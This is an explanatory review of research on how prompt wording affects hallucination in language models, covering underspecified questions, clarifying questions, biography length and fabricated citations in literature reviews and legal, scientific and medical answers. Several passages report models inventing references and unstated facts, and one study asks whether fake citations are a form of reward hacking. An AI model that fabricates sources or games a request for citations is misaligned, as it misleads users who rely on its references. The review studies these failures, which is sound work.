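The study's main result depends on a late correction. The two raters had labelled most requests for clarification as wrong answers, although the registered rules counted them as abstentions. They agreed closely because both made the same mistake. Sadi and colleagues then reviewed 468 replies with the help of an AI model and changed 247 labels to abstentions, 238 of them on reduced questions. Without the change, the error rate on reduced questions would have been as high as 68%, and the models would have appeared to abstain almost never. The correction follows the registered rules, and the original labels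 are public, so others can check it. An earlier release of the study used the uncorrected figures.

The models also had a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question, which told them to answer "accurately and concisely". Asking for concise answers gives models a reason to leave out hedges and stated assumptions, and perhaps to answer instead of asking for clarification. The same system prompt applied to both versions of each question, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. But with a different instruction, the models might have asked for clarification more than 33.7% of the time and flagged more than 5.7% of their guesses.

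The reduced questions are artificial too. Few people would open a conversation with "Of which tribe was this chief?", and in a longer conversation "this chief" would usually refer to someone already mentioned. Some reduced questions still included most of the information needed to identify the answer, while others fit many possible answers, so the results average over mild and severe gaps. Another 14 questions were defective even in full, because they asked "which of the following" without listing the options. When these were excluded, the error rate still rose from 34.1% on the full questions to 48.8% on the reduced ones, so they don't account for the effect.

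Most of the errors are probably not fabrications. If a model assumes the chief is Sitting Bull and answers "Lakota", its answer is marked wrong even though Sitting Bull was Lakota. But missing information can also lead to fabrication. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) removed necessary facts from maths and science problems and found that reasoning models often made up the missing facts and gave a definite answer. Some did so even after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning.

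### Vague questions in a sample of 369,837

In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for wording associated with hallucination in 369,837 unaltered questions. All the questions came from 13 public question-answering datasets, though the researchers call them real-world queries. Some included a passage or a list of options, and others had neither. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered them.

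To score a question's risk, Watson and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase it and kept the first six paraphrases that were close enough to the original in meaning. GPT-4o then answered each paraphrase. They rated a question "safe" if none of the six answers counted as hallucinated, "borderline" if one to three did, and "risky" if four or more did. Using six paraphrases makes the score depend less on any one phrasing.

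The test for each answer gave 60% of the weight to a language model's yes-or-no verdict and 40% to two measures of how closely the text matched the reference answer. Because the threshold was 50%, the verdict alone decided the result. The test also had no category for abstentions, so if GPT-4o asked which president the user meant, that reply presumably counted as hallucinated. This would exaggerate how often vague questions lead to fabrication. Sadi and colleagues corrected the same mistake in their own labels.

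GPT-4o also labelled each question for 17 features of its wording. The odds ratios below are for a question falling into a riskier category, adjusted for the other features.

| Feature | Share of questions | Odds ratio | Comparable questions | Added chance of "risky" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | 18% | 2.38 | 81% | 20 to 21 points |
| Complex clauses | 16% | 1.76 | 97% | 8 to 10 points |
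| Presupposition | 87% | 1.06 | 84% | 1 to 2 points |
| Clear intention | 96% | 0.85 | 23% | Not estimated |
| Answerability | 93% | 0.33 | 34% | Not estimated |

Lack of specificity had the highest odds ratio of any feature. That label covers missing referents, but also requests with no clear task, such as "Tell me about Tesla", which could mean the company, its cars or its shares. Presupposition, where a question takes something for granted, made almost no difference. This is weak evidence about false premises, because the presupposition label also applies to true premises and nearly nine in ten questions have it.

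An association like this could arise because vague questions also tend to be hard in other ways. Watson and colleagues therefore used each question's dataset and other features to estimate how likely it was to be vague, then compared vague and specific questions with similar likelihoods. The comparison works only if enough questions could plausibly have been either vague or specific. The fourth column of the table gives the share of such questions.

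On this basis, Watson and colleagues consider lack of specificity and complex clauses the best candidates for causes. They do not treat answerability or clear intention as causal, because questions with and without these features are too different to compare. The link between answerability and correct answers is also nearly true by definition, since a model can hardly give the right answer to a question that has no verifiable answer.

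Watson and colleagues describe even their best-supported comparisons as at most "quasi-causal", since questions can differ in ways that no label captures. Sadi and colleagues partly address this problem by removing the referent themselves. However, their odds ratios for wrong answers to the same question can't be compared with Watson and colleagues' odds ratios for risk categories across different questions.

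### Completing the question before asking it

Watson and colleagues recommend adding a time, place or name to vague questions, but did not test this. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, tested it on 3,824 questions from four public datasets. They used a small model, Qwen3-4B, to find underspecified questions. It matched expert labels 77% of the time, and the share of questions it flagged ranged from 16% in TriviaQA, a quiz collection, to 53% in FRAMES, a set of questions that require several facts.

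GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the flagged questions to make them complete, and each model answered the questions the other had rewritten. The table gives their F1 scores, which here measure how closely the words of an answer match the answer key.

| Dataset | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, rewritten | Gemini, original | Gemini, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0% | 57.3% | 38.8% | 50.0% |
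| HotpotQA | 34.6% | 51.8% | 41.2% | 50.6% |
| FRAMES | 24.4% | 41.6% | 37.1% | 46.5% |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% | 83.6% | 76.0% | 74.4% |

Scores rose by 9 to 20 points except on TriviaQA, whose quiz questions mostly contain enough information already. Gemini's score fell slightly on TriviaQA, but this may reflect phrasing more than correctness, because its score rose from 84.3% to 87.6% when a model judged the meaning of the answers.

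Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these gains are an upper bound, because the rewriting model could see the correct answer. They instructed it to write a question that this answer would settle "without dispute". They checked that the rewritten questions shared few words with the answers, but a question can narrow the choice to a single answer without using any of its words.

Another difficulty is that some of the improvement comes from changing questions to fit doubtful answer keys. For the question in the paper's title, the key gives Manchester City as the richest club in "the championship", and GPT-4o answered Leicester City. If the question means the second division of English football, which is called the Championship, Leicester has at least played there in recent years, while Manchester City plays in the division above. A model that has to make the key correct must therefore change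 the question.

Unlike the rewriting model, users don't know the answer, but they do know which club, year or country they mean, and the question lacks that information. Adding it probably helps them less than the table suggests, but it also helped in the paired experiment, where the full questions contained no hints about the answer.

### Letting the model ask

Users don't always notice that they have left something out, so it would help if models asked. How often models ask depends heavily on how obvious the gap is. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 575 ambiguous questions, and no model asked for clarification on more than 5% of them. Sadi and colleagues found a rate of 33.7%, probably partly because their questions, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?", were visibly incomplete. A question like Su and Cardie's "Who played Annie?" looks normal until one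 remembers that there are several films. Su and Cardie also tested older models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1.

Su and Cardie also asked the models directly whether each question was ambiguous. Nine of the ten flagged between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions, which they take as evidence that models recognise ambiguity but don't act on it. Many models also flagged clear questions, however, which weakens that evidence. GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions but also 62% of the unambiguous ones. A model that acted on such judgements would ask many needless clarifying questions.

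When Su and Cardie supplied relevant Wikipedia passages, the models answered more questions correctly but asked for clarification even less often. A passage about one film called *Annie* makes the question look answerable but doesn't identify which film the user meant.

Requiring models to ask clarifying questions can make their answers much more accurate. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InteractComp*, wrote 210 questions that each describe an obscure subject using only features it shares with a famous one. Models could search the web and put yes-or-no questions to a simulated user who had the missing details. The best of 17 models, GPT-5, got 14% right. Allowing up to 20 rounds instead of 5 raised accuracy only to 20%, because the models hardly used the extra rounds to ask questions. Requiring them to ask before answering raised it from 14% to 40%. With all the details supplied at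 the start, the best result was 71.5%.

The starting scores are low partly because of the study's design. Deng and colleagues revised any question that at least two of three test models could answer without asking for clarification, so a model that guessed was bound to do badly. The results show how much clarification from the user can help when a question is impossible to answer without it, but most everyday questions don't require it.

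The gains from asking questions vary on more ordinary tasks. In *PrepBench* (2026), a test of preparing data from written instructions, letting models ask about ambiguities raised accuracy by 4 to 28 points, depending on the model. Asking more questions did not mean better results. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), only 42% of Qwen-72B's questions were relevant to the task, and the model's overall accuracy fell slightly when it could ask.

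The strongest models still have this problem. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users restated 74 computer tasks in their own words, sometimes leaving out requirements. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met 69% of the requirements on average with the original instructions and 44% with the users' versions. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not make up the difference. Only 24% of the 609 questions the nine models asked were about something the user had left out. In 60% of the cases that lost points, the model had acted on a requirement the user did mention and got it wrong, so missing information was not the main problem.

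The value of asking a question also depends on the penalty for asking. In a building game from *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), a model gained ten points for a correct structure, lost ten for a wrong one, and lost five for asking a question. If the reply removes all doubt, a model that asks scores five points. A model that guesses with probability *p* of being right scores 20*p* − 10 on average, so asking is better whenever *p* is below 75%. In a pilot with no penalty for questions, the models asked on almost every underspecified task. A prompt that penalizes mistakes heavily and questions lightly or not at all may encourage models to ask more often.

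### Warning the model that something may be missing

A less strict alternative to requiring the model to ask a question is to tell it when not to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt that described such situations, including missing information. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often with this prompt, and the share of abstentions that were unwarranted did not increase significantly.

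Warning a model that information may be missing doesn't remove the problem. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) told small reasoning models that a task might lack information and that they should abstain if it did. The models were still worse at abstaining than at answering, and worse at abstaining than human volunteers. They often noticed the gap. On tasks that called for abstention, they identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning at most, but then continued. Every model received the warning, so the experiment doesn't show how much it helped.

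Another option is to have the model answer and state what it assumed. The user gets an answer at once and can see if it concerns the wrong person or year. None of these studies tests that instruction directly. *AmbiSteer* (2026) comes closest, but it covers models that answer questions about images. Instructing the models to ask for clarification or list the possible interpretations changed their behaviour much more than steering alone did, and combining the two worked best. Only 5.7% of the guesses in the experiment by Sadi and colleagues came with a stated assumption or a note that information was missing, so an instruction to state assumptions could improve many answers.

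Clarifying questions can also make users less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants who received them were more satisfied with the final response, spent less time checking it and were more willing to use it unchanged. A model can still give a wrong answer after asking the right question and receiving a clear reply, and these participants were more likely to leave an error in place if it concerned something the model had asked them about.

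## Broad topics against narrow ones: biographies and literature reviews

Narrowing a request can make a model more likely to fabricate, although common advice is to narrow it so that the model has less room to invent. A broad request such as "Write a biography of Harrison Ford" lets the model choose which details to give, and it can keep to the ones it has learned best. "Write about Harrison Ford's childhood" removes most of that choice and calls for details that the training text may have covered poorly.

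### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A biography can contain dozens of claims, so calling the whole answer right or wrong reveals little. FActScore, a method from 2023, splits an answer into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and checks each one against Wikipedia. "Harrison Ford is an American actor, born on July 13, 1942" contains at least three: a nationality, a profession and a birth date. The answer's factual precision is the share of its atomic facts that Wikipedia supports.

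FActScore checks statements against a single Wikipedia page, a weakness that Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. When it checks a biography of Lanny Flaherty, it rejects the true statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, because that fact is on the film's page, not Flaherty's. SAFE, a method from 2024, uses Google results instead, but takes about 28 minutes and costs half a dollar per answer. Zhao and colleagues combined the two methods, searching Google only for statements that Wikipedia did not support. On 786 statements that three people had also checked, the combined method agreed with the human verdict 89% of the time, compared with 84% for SAFE and 70% for FActScore.

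Factual precision ignores omissions, so a biography consisting of one true sentence gets 100%. It also counts fabrications and ordinary mistakes alike.

### Longer biographies and narrower ones

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, some famous and some obscure, and varied only the requested length. Precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. They repeated the test with 140 subjects other than people, such as the Hendra virus, taken from the 2024 prompt collection LongFact. Precision fell less, from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

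These losses are modest. If the first 100 words of a long biography are as accurate as a short biography, the other 400 words have a precision of about 89.5%. Those 400 words are therefore mostly true, but their share of unsupported statements is nearly twice that of the short biography.

Early errors do not seem to explain the drop in accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues put a mistake into the first sentence of each biography, such as a wrong birth date, and had GPT-4o continue from there, the rest of the text was about as accurate as without the mistake (91.2% against 90.8%). Having more of its own text to process does not seem to make the model less accurate either. A 200-word section on a person's career had a precision of about 92.5% whether 100 or 400 words came before it.

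Zhao and colleagues favour a third explanation, which they call facts exhaustion, in which the model gives its most reliable facts first and then has to fill the remaining space with details it has learned less well. They tested it with answers of about 400 words that covered either one or two parts of a person's life.

| Parts of the biography | Two parts per answer, 200 words each | One part per answer, 400 words |
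|---|---|---|
| Early life and career | 88.3% | 86.0% |
| Early life and personal life | 85.4% | 82.5% |

Precision was two to three points lower when the model had to write 400 words about one part of a topic. All the answers were equally long, so total length can't explain the difference. Narrowing a request without shortening the answer is therefore likely to produce slightly more errors.

The choice of part made a bigger difference. The 200-word career sections were about as accurate as general biographies of that length (92.5% and 92.2%). Early life and career together scored 88.3%, so early life alone must have scored about 84%, roughly eight points below a general biography, assuming that both parts contributed a similar number of statements. This is a rough calculation across separate experiments, but the result makes sense, since most public figures are known for their careers and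 little is on record about their childhoods.

These results all come from one model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Earlier studies disagreed about the effect of length, and at least one found no more hallucinations in longer descriptions than in shorter ones.

### Six literature reviews by GPT-4o

In a literature review, the model has to recall publications as well as facts. Linardon (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write six reviews in June 2025, each in a new session. They covered major depression, which is widely known and heavily researched; binge eating disorder, which is less well known and less researched; and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance that others barely notice, which has the least research of the three. For each disorder, GPT-4o wrote one general review of its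 causes, effects on society and treatments, and one specialised review of digital treatments only. Every prompt asked for about 2,000 words and at least 20 peer-reviewed sources.

Linardon classed a citation as fabricated if no real publication closely matched its title and authors. By that standard, 35 of the 176 citations (19.9%) were fabricated. Of the 141 real ones, 77 were correct in every detail. The last column of the table gives the share of all citations that were both real and free of errors.

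| Disorder | Review | Fabricated citations | Error-free, among real citations | Error-free, among all citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | General | 1 of 35 (3%) | 26 of 34 (76%) | 74% |
| Major depression | Specialised | 3 of 33 (9%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 45% |
| Binge eating | General | 6 of 36 (17%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 50% |
| Binge eating | Specialised | 11 of 24 (46%) | 8 of 13 (62%) | 33% |
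| Body dysmorphic | General | 10 of 31 (32%) | 3 of 21 (14%) | 10% |
| Body dysmorphic | Specialised | 4 of 17 (24%) | 7 of 13 (54%) | 41% |

The disorder mattered a great deal. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its citations on major depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. Among the real citations, 64%, 60% and 29% were free of errors. (The paper's abstract gives the last figure as 59%, but its own counts, 10 out of 34, make it 29%.)

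Narrowing the topic had no consistent effect. Across all three disorders, 24% of citations in the specialised reviews were fabricated, against 17% in the general ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For binge eating disorder, the fabrication rate nearly tripled. For major depression, fabrication stayed rare, but the share of real citations without errors fell from 76% to 50%. For body dysmorphic disorder, the specialised review was more accurate, mainly because the real citations in the general review had so many errors.

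A plausible explanation is that narrowing a prompt helps when the narrower topic is well documented and hurts when it is not. Linardon notes that more than 100 clinical trials have tested digital treatments for depression, compared with about a dozen for binge eating disorder and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. A request for 20 sources is easy to meet for depression but hard for binge eating disorder, so part of the harm may come from the number of sources required.

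This explanation accounts for the results on binge eating disorder and the low fabrication rate on depression, but it wrongly predicts that the specialised review of body dysmorphic disorder would be the worst of the six. GPT-4o gave only 17 of the 20 required citations in that review, and stopping early may have prevented some fabrications. That would not explain why the real citations also had fewer errors. Narrowing the topic also made the citations on depression worse, so none of the three disorders shows a clear benefit from pointing the model to well-documented material.

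The experiment is also too small to be conclusive. GPT-4o wrote each review only once, and the statistical tests treat the 176 citations as independent even though those within a review come from the same output. The comparison for binge eating disorder is between one general review and one specialised review, so the evidence for a difference is weaker than the reported *P* value of 0.01 suggests.

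Someone checking such a review by hand cannot rely on a working link to confirm that a citation is real, because 21 of the 33 fabricated citations with DOIs linked to real but unrelated articles.

### Economics and psychology topics

Studies that cover more topics give better evidence that narrow requests can increase fabrication. For *ChatGPT Hallucinates Non-existent Citations*, Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval (2024) wrote prompts for every topic in the *Journal of Economic Literature* classification, at three levels of detail. More than 30% of GPT-3.5's citations and more than 20% of GPT-4's did not exist, and both models did worse as the prompts became more specific. Buchanan's *GPT-4 Generates Fake Citations* reports that only 57% of GPT-4's citations were real at the most specific level, and attributes the decline to a lack of training data on niche topics.

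The same team reran its prompts in April 2025 on a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (2025) reports that at least a third of the references were still not real, but it does not give separate figures for broad and narrow prompts.

Erdem, Hassett and Egriboyun (2024), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Chatbots in Financial Literature*, cite a 2023 study of healthcare references that also found fewer hallucinations on broad topics than on narrow ones. This agrees with the economics results, which showed more errors on narrower topics, although they describe the two as conflicting. Linardon mentions an exception, a small psychiatric test of Google's Bard. None of Bard's ten citations on a broad topic was accurate, whereas all five on a specific topic led to real papers but named the wrong authors.

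Lehr, Caliskan and colleagues (2024) tested breadth most directly in *ChatGPT as Research Scientist*. They chose 25 psychology topics at five levels of breadth, most of them about the Implicit Association Test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations. Google Scholar searches found tens of thousands of papers or more on the broadest topics, but fewer than 200 on the narrowest, such as using the test to predict dentists' treatment decisions. They then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 20 influential articles on each topic.

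Fabrication rose as the topics narrowed. It then fell on the narrowest ones because the models often responded that they knew of no such articles. On the five narrowest topics, GPT-3.5 supplied 60 of the 100 references requested and GPT-4 only 5. Lehr and colleagues counted as correct every requested reference that a model did not supply, which makes very narrow topics look safer than they are for someone who needs references. When they excluded these missing references, the estimated effect of breadth nearly tripled. Overall, 39% of the references that GPT-3.5 gave were fabricated, as were 7% of GPT-4's. These figures include real papers cited with serious errors, such as the wrong authors.

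The trend was clear for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4, which suggests that a narrow topic increases fabrication less if the model readily abstains. GPT-4's rate was also low partly because Lehr and colleagues left out of the main count the chats in which it described its references as hypothetical or possibly unreal. With these chats included, 23% of GPT-4's references were fictional, although 84% of the fictional ones came with a warning.

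Narrow topics also made real references less useful. Both models found relevant articles on the broadest topics but failed on the narrowest, where they might cite a real paper on gender stereotypes that had nothing to do with the requested aspect. Before asking a model for 20 papers on a topic, a user could check how many a search engine finds, as Lehr and colleagues did.

### How well known the topic is

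In the economics and psychology studies, the narrower topics were also more obscure, so breadth and familiarity changed together. Narrow but famous topics help show which of the two matters.

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had errors, and 17 matched no real paper. References on vision transformers, a type of model for images, were among the most accurate, ahead of those on the broader topic of transformers. Niimi attributes this to several landmark papers in the field that other researchers cite very often. The ranking is only suggestive because it rests on five references per topic.

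The evidence on individual papers is stronger. Among the references to real papers, GPT-4.1 tended to reproduce a paper's details more accurately the more often it had been cited (*r* = 0.75). Above about 1,200 citations, the model reproduced the bibliographic details almost word for word. It recalled titles and first authors most easily, but journals, volumes and page numbers only for much more heavily cited papers.

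That order may explain Linardon's puzzling result on depression. If GPT-4o had learned the titles of papers on digital treatments but not their details, narrowing the topic would produce few fabrications and many errors, as it did. The share of volume numbers that were wrong rose from 12% in the general review of depression to 33% in the specialised review, and the share of wrong titles rose from zero to 13%.

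Larger differences appear between whole fields. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four fields and searched for each reference in three databases. The share without a confirmed match was 26.6% in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser suggests that the training text contains far more freely available AI research than engineering research, which mostly appears in subscription journals. Of the unmatched references, 58% narrowly missed the threshold for a match and were probably real papers, while only 6% resembled no known publication.

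Naser also found that asking for "seminal and foundational" references instead of "recent and influential" ones reduced the share without a confirmed match from 74.1% to 55.0%. The share fell for all ten models. Both figures are far above the study's overall rate of 42%, probably because they come from only some of the prompts, so the difference between them is more informative than the figures themselves. The change probably helped because older, famous works appear many times in the training text, while recent ones may not appear at all. It is of little use to someone who needs recent research.

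Erdem and colleagues found a similar pattern in finance, where they asked chatbots for ten references on each of 15 topics. They called a topic new if the real papers the chatbots cited on it were less than ten years old on average. GPT-4o got at least one detail wrong in 11.3% of its references on old topics and 30.0% on new ones, but with so few topics, that gap could be due to chance. The gap was wider for OpenAI's o1-preview, at 7.5% against 37.1%, and less likely to be due to chance. A recent topic is not necessarily a poorly known one, though. Among the new topics, GPT-4o's rate was 80% on cybersecurity in financial services but only 10% on sustainable investing.

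### Results from newer models

No later study appears to have repeated Linardon's six reviews on a current model. The closest evidence comes from tests of newer versions of ChatGPT on medical topics, but OpenAI has since replaced those versions with stronger models.

In a 2026 cardiology test, *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, ChatGPT-5 fabricated ten citations. Nine were on a broad but still emerging topic, and none were on the established topics, so a broad request does not prevent fabrication when the literature is new. But the emerging topic also had the longest list, 22 articles, and every fabrication came after the eleventh reference, so the number of articles requested may have contributed as much as the topic. ChatGPT-5 fabricated nothing in lists of up to ten. However, *GhostCite* (2026), which tested 13 models, found that the number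 requested had no consistent effect.

Fabrication rates in specialised medical fields still vary widely. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that 7% of 2,736 references on orthopaedic guidelines were fabricated. In neurocritical care, a small subspecialty, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports rates of 27% for GPT and 50% for xAI's Grok. Neither paper tests broad requests against narrow ones, and their prompts differ too much to compare the two fields.

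A model can also respond to narrow topics by repeating one real paper. In *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, the model had to find references for 15 categories of a single surgical problem, and it gave the same review article in more than half of them. That article accounted for most of the fully correct references. Counting correct references would therefore overstate the model's performance, because a user with 15 separate questions would mostly have received the same paper.

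## Asking for citations from memory

In almost every study of invented references, including those by Linardon and by Chen and colleagues, the researchers ask a model for references. These studies show how many of the references are false, but they can't show how the request itself affects fabrication, because they include no answers from a model that wasn't asked for sources.

*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023), the usual historical baseline, has the same gap. In the study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote 42 short papers on subjects typical of first-year college essays, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge. Every prompt asked for a bibliography with at least five scholarly sources. In April 2023, 55% of the 222 works that GPT-3.5 cited did not exist, compared with 18% of the 414 that GPT-4 cited. Because GPT-4 cited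 nearly twice as many works per paper, the number of invented works fell less sharply, from about 2.9 to 1.8 per paper. Both models invented 70% of the book chapters they cited.

*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that ChatGPT-5 invented only 7% of its references on orthopaedic guidelines, but that fewer than half of the references were correct in every detail. Only 8% of the queries produced a fully correct set of references. The drop from 18% to 7% is only a rough measure of progress, because the subjects and prompts differ from those of 2023 and ChatGPT-5 may have searched the web.

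### The same 900 questions with four prompts

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, supplied the missing comparison by asking the same models 900 questions in four ways. The questions are split equally among US federal court rulings, scientific papers and medical papers. In each field, 100 questions are about well-known sources, 100 about obscure sources that only 2 to 49 other works have cited, and 100 about sources that do not exist. To check that the invented sources did not exist, Naboulsi searched four databases and discarded any title that came close to a real one.

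The models received each question in these forms:

- the question alone;
- the question with a request for "at least two academic citations supporting your claim", including authors, year, title, and venue or DOI;
- the question with a request for a thorough answer of at least three paragraphs, and no mention of sources;
- the question with an instruction to say so plainly if the model isn't certain that a source exists, because "uncertainty is preferred over a wrong citation".

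The request for a longer answer is a control, because asking for citations may also make answers longer, and a longer answer has more room for citations, real or fabricated. If length were the whole explanation, asking for three paragraphs would cause about as many fabrications as asking for two citations.

Naboulsi tested twelve checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training) from three open model families, two built on Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and one on the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 (13 billion). Each family has a base model, a version trained to imitate example answers, a version trained further on preferences between pairs of answers, and the final release. Each checkpoint answered every question from memory once with each prompt, for a total of 43,200 answers. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and the analysis plan before querying any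 model.

An answer counts as fabricated if at least one of its citations is, so an answer that cites nothing counts as free of fabrication. Software looked up each citation in scholarly and legal databases, and a language model with web search then judged those that the databases had not confirmed. A citation of a real work with the wrong year still counts as real, but one that pairs a real title with another paper's authors counts as fabricated.

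### The effect of asking for two citations

In post-trained models, asking for at least two citations raised the share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34.2% to 73.7%. Asking for a longer answer raised it only to about 45%.

| Post-trained models: answers with a fabricated citation | Corrected scoring | Scoring as registered | Corrected scoring, raw share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 34.2% | 31.7% | 39.5% |
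| Longer answer | 45.5% | 44.7% | 47.1% |
| Two citations | 73.7% | 57.2% | 68.9% |

The first two columns of figures are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between questions and between checkpoints, and the last column gives raw proportions. Asking for citations did clearly more harm than asking for a longer answer under both scorings. The length request produced less than a third of the increase that the citation request did under the corrected scoring, and about half under the registered scoring.

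There are two scorings because Naboulsi's original plan to trust every citation that matched a database record failed. A hand check of 150 citations included 20 that had passed this way, and 8 of those were fabricated. Naboulsi therefore had the judging model recheck 6,852 matched citations, and it rejected 27%. The correction raised the fabrication rate most for answers to the citation request, because they contained the most matched citations.

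The corrected figures are probably closer to the truth, but they may be somewhat high, because the recheck covered only answers that still counted as clean and so could only raise them. The same hand check found that the judging model was wrong about one in five of the citations it called fabricated. The judging model also became stricter partway through the project, when the share of citations it judged fabricated rose from 37% to 49% and stayed there, although the mix of material had not changed. Naboulsi found no clear sign that this shift affected one prompt more than another, apart from one test that pointed to the prompt allowing uncertainty. Naboulsi did all the hand checks alone. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its exact size, which is probably between the 25 points of one scoring and the 40 of the other.

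Across base and post-trained models combined, the share of answers with a fabricated citation tripled from 18% to 54% for legal questions and rose by about ten points in the other two fields. The wording of the prompt may be partly responsible for the larger increase in law. The request for "academic citations" didn't suit court rulings, and a model could meet it only by adding journal articles or by forcing a case into the wrong format.

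### Base models and closed models

Naboulsi later added three checkpoints from the registered list: Meta's post-trained Llama 3.1 70B, and the base and post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The increase in post-trained models was about the same as before, from 35.2% to 74.9%. The result for base models changed because Qwen behaved differently from the others.

| Base model | Question alone | Two citations |
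|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.8% | 71.7% |

The OLMo base model cited something in 5% of its answers across all four prompts, compared with 76% for the final release. A model that cites nothing can't invent a citation, so the low figures do not mean that base models are careful. A base model only continues text, and the most likely continuation of an instruction may not be an answer that follows it. Naboulsi does not know why the Qwen base model reacts like a post-trained one. Its first stage of training may have included many instructions with answers, but the study has no evidence on that.

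The main experiment included no closed models, and all its checkpoints date from 2024. In a pilot on one closed model, Claude Haiku, asking for a longer answer had a larger effect than asking for citations, the reverse of the order in the main experiment. Compared with the question alone, asking for a longer answer multiplied the odds of a fabricated citation by 6.3, and asking for citations multiplied them by 2.8. The pilot was small and exploratory, but it is a good reason not to assume that the figures for open models apply to commercial chatbots.

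### How much of the rise comes from citing more

An answer counts as fabricated if it contains even one false citation, so the share of fabricated answers can rise when answers include more citations, even if each citation is as reliable as before. If half of a model's citations are false, at random, an answer with one citation has a 50% chance of containing a false one, and an answer with two has a 75% chance.

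The table shows how the prompts changed citing, with base and post-trained models together. The last two columns are calculated from Naboulsi's published rates.

| Prompt | Answers that cite | Citations per answer | Answers with a fabricated citation | Fabricated share of the answers that cite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 67.7% | 0.87 | 34% | 50% |
| Longer answer | 70.2% | 0.97 | 37% | 53% |
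| Two citations | 66.6% | 1.48 | 52% | 78% |
| Uncertainty allowed | 31.9% | 0.46 | 11% | 35% |

Asking for citations raised the average number of citations in answers that had any from about 1.3 to 2.2. It did not raise the share of answers with citations, partly because most base models stopped citing. When the models received the question alone, half of the citing answers contained at least one false citation. If every citation were equally likely to be false, that would imply a chance of about 41% per citation. With 2.2 citations per answer, the same chance would produce at least one false citation in 69% of citing answers. The actual share was 78%, so the extra citations could account for about two thirds of the rise. This rough calculation probably overstates the effect of the number of citations, since false citations tend to occur together on the hardest questions. It also mixes two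 kinds of model.

Naboulsi's own adjustment is consistent with this. Across the fifteen checkpoints, the odds ratio for the citation request was 6.75 times as large in post-trained models as in base models. After adjustment for the number of citations, it was 2.28 times as large, or 1.48 times under the registered scoring. The adjustment can't separate the two effects cleanly, because the request causes the extra citations.

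The distinction matters little to someone checking the references, since false ones appear in either case, but it matters more to someone writing the prompt. A request for two citations also sets a small quota. If much of the harm comes from the number requested, asking for one source should cause less of it, though Naboulsi did not vary the number.

Asking for sources also reduced the share of answers whose citations all passed checking, from about 34% to 14%. The drop is partly due to the base models that stopped citing, and partly because an answer with two citations has to get both right. Even so, a user who asks for sources to make an answer easier to trust is less likely to get one with only sound citations.

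### Allowing the model to be uncertain

The instruction that allowed uncertainty instead reduced fabrication for every kind of question. The rates below combine base and post-trained models.

| Questions about | Question alone | Longer answer | Two citations | Uncertainty allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known sources | 16% | 14% | 45% | 11% |
| Obscure sources | 29% | 30% | 51% | 8% |
| Sources that don't exist | 55% | 68% | 61% | 14% |

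Naboulsi gives no separate figure for post-trained models, but the other published rates imply that about 14% of their answers contained a fabricated citation under this instruction, compared with 39.5% for the question alone.

The models achieved this largely by citing less. Citations per answer fell from 0.87 to 0.46, and the share of answers with any citation fell by more than half. Among the answers that still cited something, the share with a fabrication fell from about 50% to 35%, so the models left out citations more often when they would have been wrong. The share of answers with only sound citations also fell, from about 34% to 21%. Per hundred answers, the instruction removed about 22 with a fabricated citation and 13 or 14 with only sound ones, which is worthwhile for anyone who would otherwise have to look up every reference.

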